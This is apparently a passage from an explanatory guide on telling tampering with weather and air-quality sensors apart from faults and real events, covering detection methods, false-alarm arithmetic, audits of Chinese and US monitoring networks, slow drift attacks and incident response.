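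Training on altered examples, known as adversarial training, is a common defence for other kinds of models, and Deng and colleagues suggest using FABLE's examples for this. Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to be too expensive for the largest weather models, or to make their forecasts less accurate. A developer who tries it should repeat the tests on natural extremes, because a model that reacts less to small changes in its inputs might also miss the early signs of a real storm.

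A weather centre can also compare the learned forecast with one from a physics-based model. Changes designed to mislead one model should affect a very different one more like random noise, so the two forecasts would diverge. Imgrund and colleagues point out that checking only forecasts of extreme weather would miss an attack that hides a storm, so the centre would have to compare every forecast. A disagreement wouldn't prove tampering, because the learned model may be right and the physics-based one wrong.

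If the two forecasts disagree about a dangerous event, the centre can repeat the assimilation several times, leaving out a different satellite or group of stations each time. If a storm disappears from the forecast when one source is left out, that source deserves a closer look. The storm may still be real, since one satellite is sometimes the only instrument that has observed it developing.

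## Telling manipulation from faults, drift and real events

When a reading looks wrong, the operator has to decide whether the instrument failed, someone tampered with it, or the air really changed. Deleting a real smoke reading as a fault leaves people exposed to the smoke, while investigating every fault as sabotage soon takes more staff than the operator has.

### Six questions for a suspicious reading

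An investigator can start with the questions they can answer from stored data, then move to those that need other organisations or a site visit. The table applies these questions to two invented cases, the first of which resembles the readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026.

| Question | Temperature rises 4 °C in 12 minutes at one station | PM2.5 jumps from 20 to 300 µg/m³ at one sensor |
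|---|---|---|
| Is it physically possible? | Yes, though unusual in the evening | Yes, in smoke |
| Do neighbours agree? | No | No |
| Do other variables at the station agree? | Humidity falls, but wind and pressure stay steady | Carbon monoxide rises too |
| Does an independent source agree? | No, weather radar shows no storm | Yes, the fire service has a call from an address upwind |
| Does anyone gain? | People who bet on the day's high | Nobody obvious |
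| Do logs show access? | No, but nobody records who approaches the fence | No |

Real weather can produce a jump like the one in the first case. In a heat burst, dry air sinks quickly from a dying thunderstorm and warms as the pressure on it rises, so the temperature climbs at night while humidity drops. Heat bursts also bring strong gusts. The steady wind and empty radar image in this case are therefore evidence against one.

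As in Paris, the fall in humidity suggests that the air really warmed, but a heater could have caused the warming. In *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, Panoff, Dutta and colleagues classify heating the air near a thermometer as an attack through the channel the sensor is built to measure.

In the second case, the lack of a rise at neighbouring sensors is weak evidence against a real plume, because a narrow plume can pass between them. Rain can be just as local, and may fall at one station while another a few kilometres away stays dry (Tematelewo, 2024, *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*). Here, the carbon monoxide reading and the emergency call confirm the fire. If nobody had reported a fire, the investigator could check whether sensors downwind rose later, or send someone to look.

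Motive comes late in the order because it can bias how the other evidence is judged, and because somebody gains from almost any reading. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* reports that members of a weather forum considered explanations such as user error after the first Paris temperature jump and turned to the bets only after the second.

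Investigators can often find an innocent explanation in the access logs, such as a technician's visit. An empty log is weak evidence that nobody accessed the sensor if it covers only remote logins. Investigators should copy logs and camera recordings at the start, even if they read them last, because many systems overwrite them.

### What the main detectors need

The simplest detector is a range limit, which needs only some knowledge of the local climate. *BRUCE (Bayesian Rio Urban Climate Estimator)* (2026), a model of air temperature in Rio de Janeiro, accepts daily medians and maxima between 7 and 45 °C. A range that wide catches broken sensors but would miss a false rise of four degrees on a mild day.

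A limit on the rate of change can detect a brief spike only if readings are frequent. The Spokesman-Review reports that on 15 April the Paris station read 61 °F (16 °C) at 9 pm, 72 °F (22 °C) at 9:30 pm and 61 °F again at 10 pm. A check that used only on-the-hour readings would have compared 16 °C with 16 °C and missed the spike, even though it had changed the day's maximum.

*WIND-Bench* (2026), a data set of US wind measurements, removes isolated spikes from hourly data and runs the filter twice to catch spikes that last two readings. It also compares station readings with a weather model on a 3 km grid. Either check could remove a real gust that affected a single station.

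Predicting a station's readings from its neighbours requires a dense network and a record of how its stations normally differ. In Rio, an official station and a citizen's station 248 metres apart differed by about 1.2 °C in daily median temperature over 83 days, with a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, although their daily maxima were almost identical. An alarm set at three standard deviations from the usual gap would miss a false change of almost 3 °C in the daily median.

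Rank correlation compares only the order of readings from low to high, so it doesn't require their values to match. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Spatio-Temporal Models for Wind Speed Prediction* (2025) uses it to remove private stations in Ireland whose readings conflict with those of trusted neighbours. A station that always reads 30% too low would pass this check, because the error doesn't change the order of its readings.

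Tematelewo tested four neighbour-based methods on simulated blocked rain gauges. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Someone hoping to collect on drought insurance could produce the same record by covering a gauge, so the tests are relevant to tampering as well as to blockage by dust.

The table shows the shortest average delay before an alarm when 5% of the gauges were blocked. It includes only settings that missed at most 5% of the blocked gauges and kept false alarms to at most 20% of all alarms.

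| Method | Oklahoma, about 80 stations | Kenya, 23 stations |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mixture model, using up to five neighbours | 10 days | 20 days |
| Kernel regression, a weighted average of neighbours | 16 days | 70 days |
| Joint Gaussian model of the whole network | 16 days | 75 days |
| FZ-filter, the simplest of the four | 50 days | 130 days |

Rain in Kenya is less frequent and more local, so there are fewer chances to detect a blocked gauge by comparing it with a working neighbour. The conditional mixture model was fastest, but it needs at least a year of training data for each station and its neighbours.

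All four methods examine one station at a time, so they perform poorly when neighbouring gauges fail together, for example after a sandstorm. In Kenya, none of them met the limits for clusters of three or more blocked gauges at the network's edge. In Oklahoma, the conditional mixture model failed for clusters of six or more, because every neighbour it used could be blocked. Tematelewo's own methods search for the set of faulty gauges that would explain all the inconsistencies at once, and two of them did better on clusters.

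Checking consistency between variables requires several instruments at one site and a known relation between the quantities they measure. For example, PM2.5 can't exceed PM10 in the same air, because PM10 includes the finer particles. An attacker who controls the station's computer can keep such relations intact by replaying genuine readings from another day.

Learned anomaly detectors can combine all these signals, but they need long records of normal operation and preferably examples of attacks. *AquaFusionNet* (2025) uses microscope images and sensor readings to detect contaminated water. In its developers' six-month test at seven sites, laboratory tests did not confirm 2.3% of its high-risk alerts, and it missed 1.1% of the contamination events that laboratories confirmed. A version without images missed 3.8% of rare events that were visible under the microscope but barely affected the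 sensors. These rates do not measure how well it detects tampering.

Labelled examples of real attacks are scarce. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a paper on medical sensors, explains that no public patient-monitoring data set has labels for real attacks, so researchers inject false data of their own. For air monitoring, *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) notes that China's environment ministry named cities where officials had tampered with stations but did not release the exact hours of the tampering.

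Published detection rates therefore mostly describe attacks the testers thought of. They can also depend on an alarm threshold that no operator could have chosen in advance. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tests a detector on data from a model water-treatment plant, and in one version sets the threshold to the value that gives the best F1 score on labelled evaluation data. An operator without labelled attacks would have to set the threshold from normal data, for instance at the level that only 1% of normal readings exceed.

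Real attackers also adjust to what they see. In the Xi'an case, officials sometimes took the cotton out when readings became "too low" and put it back when pollution rose, according to a news report cited in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025). Deliberately altered readings lowered the detection rates of the models that Meskini and colleagues tested. In the GenCast study, a test that favoured the defender caught only about 3% of the false wind and heat forecasts.

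### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if falsified readings are rare. Suppose a network has collected 100,000 sensor-days of data, which would take forty sensors almost seven years, and someone falsified 10 of them. A detector catches 95% of falsified days and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

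share of alarms that are true = 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Staff would have to investigate about 106 alarms for each falsified day they found.

A second check on the flagged days greatly raises the share of alarms that are true if it has the same rates as the first and its errors are independent. It keeps about 9 of the true alarms and 10 of the false ones, so about 47% of the remaining alarms are true. But the two checks together miss about one falsified day in ten.

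However, errors from different checks are rarely independent. A grass fire can make a sensor's readings change faster than the set limit and also differ from those of its neighbours. Two methods that rely on the same neighbours both go wrong when those neighbours give bad readings. If the second check repeats 30% of the first check's false alarms, about 300 false alarms remain and only 3% of the remaining alarms are true.

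Two checks can also miss the same manipulation, because a careful forger will try to satisfy both. They are less likely to fail together if they use different instruments and different kinds of evidence, such as a comparison with neighbouring sensors and an inspection of the inlet.

Knowing who would gain from a false reading can reduce false alarms before any second check. Suppose someone would benefit on only 1,000 of the 100,000 sensor-days, and all ten falsified days are among them. Checking only those 1,000 gives 9.5 true alarms and about 10 false ones. This benefit disappears if the threat model omits the actual attacker.

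The calculation also shows why results for common faults don't carry over to rare tampering. If 5% of sensor-days were faulty, as in the rain-gauge test, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Studies also differ in what they mean by "false alarm rate". Tematelewo uses it for the share of alarms that are false, which is about 99% in the example above. Others use it for the share of genuine days that the detector flags, which is 1% in that example.

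### Audits of whole networks

An auditor can find signs of misreporting across a network by comparing the official record with one that local officials don't control, without identifying any particular reading as false. Fisman and colleagues did this for 1,472 Chinese stations after a 2016 reform put six private firms in charge of running them. The reform was meant to keep city governments away from the instruments.

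Cities then began to give other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The probability of such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed one, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution. Satellite-based estimates of PM2.5 within 10 km of the stations did not change significantly.

The researchers suspect implicit collusion, but cities could also have cleaned up the air right beside the monitors. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that found that official documents from 72 cities mentioned measures near monitors, such as dust suppression and traffic restrictions. Satellite heat data in that study showed that industrial activity was 10.1% less likely within 3 km of monitors. A satellite estimate averaged over a wider area could miss such a local improvement.

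Two findings make a real clean-up a less convincing explanation. Fisman and colleagues found that penalties for air pollution fell among firms within 15 km of a station, compared with firms further away. The study described by HKUST found that humidity near monitors rose after they became automatic, which would fit water spraying. But the satellite estimates are much less precise than the station readings, so a small real improvement remains possible.

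Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) covers a September 2025 report by the U.S. EPA's inspector general on missing air-monitor readings. Fine-particle pollution was about 4% higher when some daily monitors were off, and 9% higher when monitors that measure every third day were off. At nearly 36% of the less frequent monitors, the air was worse on average when they were offline. The 36% figure is hard to interpret, because chance alone would produce this result at about half of the monitors unless the auditors counted only clear differences.

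Paul Bergstrand, who worked on the evaluation, said in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026) that monitors are often off for normal reasons, such as schedules and repairs. If those were the only reasons, pollution should be the same whether the monitors are on or off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) designed a sharper test, which checks whether monitors stop when local governments have issued a bad-air alert. The alerts are based on forecasts, so the test helps distinguish a decision to skip monitoring from an instrument failure caused by thick smoke.

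Turiel and Kaufmann compared official PM2.5 readings in five Chinese cities with those from monitors at US embassies and consulates, from January 2015 to June 2017. For each city, they estimated the usual relation between the embassy reading and an average of the official stations, then counted the hours when the readings departed significantly from it. They expected 1,012 such hours by chance among 101,245 and found 1,390, with an excess in every city except Shanghai. In 68% of the 1,390 hours, the official figure was lower than the embassy reading implied.

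They also found more divergences when the embassy reading was high, and argue that officials hide pollution peaks. Part of that pattern would appear even without fraud, because the embassy reading helps determine whether an hour counts as a divergence. Selecting hours with high embassy readings favours hours when that reading was high relative to the official one. Scoring forecasts only on record days produces the same selection effect.

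As a control, the researchers compared five pairs of nearby stations in Taiwan and found no excess divergences, which is good evidence that the test doesn't find them everywhere. But the Taiwanese comparisons were between single stations, while the Chinese comparison was between one embassy monitor and an average of eight to twelve stations. A single monitor picks up local peaks that an average smooths out. Shanghai's normal result suggests that this difference can't fully explain the Chinese divergences.

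An older comparison with US embassy data used the rule that PM2.5 can't exceed PM10, which includes it. Dialogue Earth reports that over two years the embassy's PM2.5 readings in Beijing were higher than the city's PM10 readings nearly a third of the time. This suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because the monitors stood in different places.

Auditors can also look for too many readings just below a politically important threshold. Chinese cities once earned full credit for air quality if at least 85% of days had a pollution index below 100. Turiel and Kaufmann describe earlier research that found a sharp break in readings at 100 in about half of 86 cities from 2001 to 2010. The breaks were clearer on calm days with good visibility, when pollution would have been harder for residents to notice. Officials could legitimately keep some days below 100 by restricting traffic when the forecast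 was close to that level, but this should produce a gradual bulge instead of a sharp break.

*Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, by Stoerk (2015), found the same surplus of days just below the threshold in Beijing's official data but not in the embassy's. The study also used Benford's Law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of data. About 30% of the numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. The official readings fitted the law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013, while the fit of the embassy's readings did not change.

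Stoerk concludes that misreporting probably ended in 2012, while Turiel and Kaufmann believe that it continued in another form. Both results could be right, because the surplus of 378 divergent hours is only 0.4% of Turiel and Kaufmann's data, too little to change the frequency of leading digits much.

Differences between instruments can also cause a discrepancy without any manipulation. Newslaundry's *Fight To Breathe* covers a report on Indian air pollution that recommends analysing data from continuous and manual monitors separately.

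### When an attacker moves slowly

A slow change may never produce a suspicious reading. Meskini and colleagues mention attacks that gradually alter industrial control systems to avoid alarms, although they didn't test one. Automatic recalibration makes such an attack easier because it can process each small step as ordinary drift.

Suppose forty sensors match themselves to one reference station every month. The true PM2.5 level stays at 40 µg/m³, but someone lowers the station's readings by a further 1 µg/m³ each month. An alarm goes off if the station and the sensors differ by more than 5 µg/m³ just before recalibration. The last three columns show this gap under three different rules:

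| Month | Station reads | Gap with unlimited correction | Gap with total correction limited to 3 | Gap from sensors with a frozen calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 34 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 31 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 28 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

With unlimited correction, the alarm never goes off, and after a year the whole network reads 12 µg/m³ too low. The alarm goes off in the sixth month if the operator uses a frozen reference, which is never adjusted automatically, and in the ninth if the operator limits the total correction.

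The limit has to apply to the total correction since the last physical check, because a limit of 3 µg/m³ per month would allow every step in this example. Ordinary drift will also eventually reach a sensible limit, but a sensor that has needed that much correction is due for a physical check anyway.

Sensors with a frozen calibration still age, so they work as a reference only if the operator stores spares or tests them regularly with gas or particles of known concentration. Outside records, such as satellite estimates, can also serve as a reference. In the Chinese data, satellite estimates stayed roughly level after the 2016 reform while the stations' readings kept falling. Comparing the stations only with one another might not have revealed this gap.

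### Responding to a suspected falsification

The operator should first flag the doubtful readings and keep them out of public averages, recalibration and model training. If the cause might be a fire, the operator can still show the readings as unconfirmed and alert the fire service.

People who act on the data also need to know. At the Paris airport, they include air traffic controllers, who use weather readings to choose runways and space aircraft, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*.

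The next task is to preserve the raw voltages, the original messages, every calibration version and the access records as evidence. China's environment ministry removes hourly readings from its site after 48 hours, so Turiel and Kaufmann could study them only because an independent website had saved them. Technicians should photograph the instrument before touching it and replace it instead of cleaning it, because after cleaning no one can tell whether dust or cotton was blocking the inlet.

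When correcting the record, the operator should keep the original values available beside the new ones, with the date and reason for each change. If nobody can reconstruct the true value, the record should show a gap or a range. The operator also has to recalculate everything that used the false readings, such as daily maxima, city averages and the calibrations of other sensors.

Models trained on the false readings need retraining from a clean date. The safest is the last date on which the station passed an independent check, because tampering may begin long before the first alarm. China's ministry found tampering in the cities of Xinyu and Xinyang in September and October 2017. Turiel and Kaufmann tested the two stations and found excess divergences in those months, in seven of the twenty earlier two-month periods, and in none of the fourteen later ones. They infer that the tampering had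 started well before anyone caught it.

Suppose a station passed a check on 1 June and raised an alarm on 1 October. The operator would leave all its data since 1 June out of retraining, and data from any sensor calibrated against it since then, until someone can show which readings were sound. If the remaining data are too old to represent the sensors' present condition, retraining has to wait for a new co-location.
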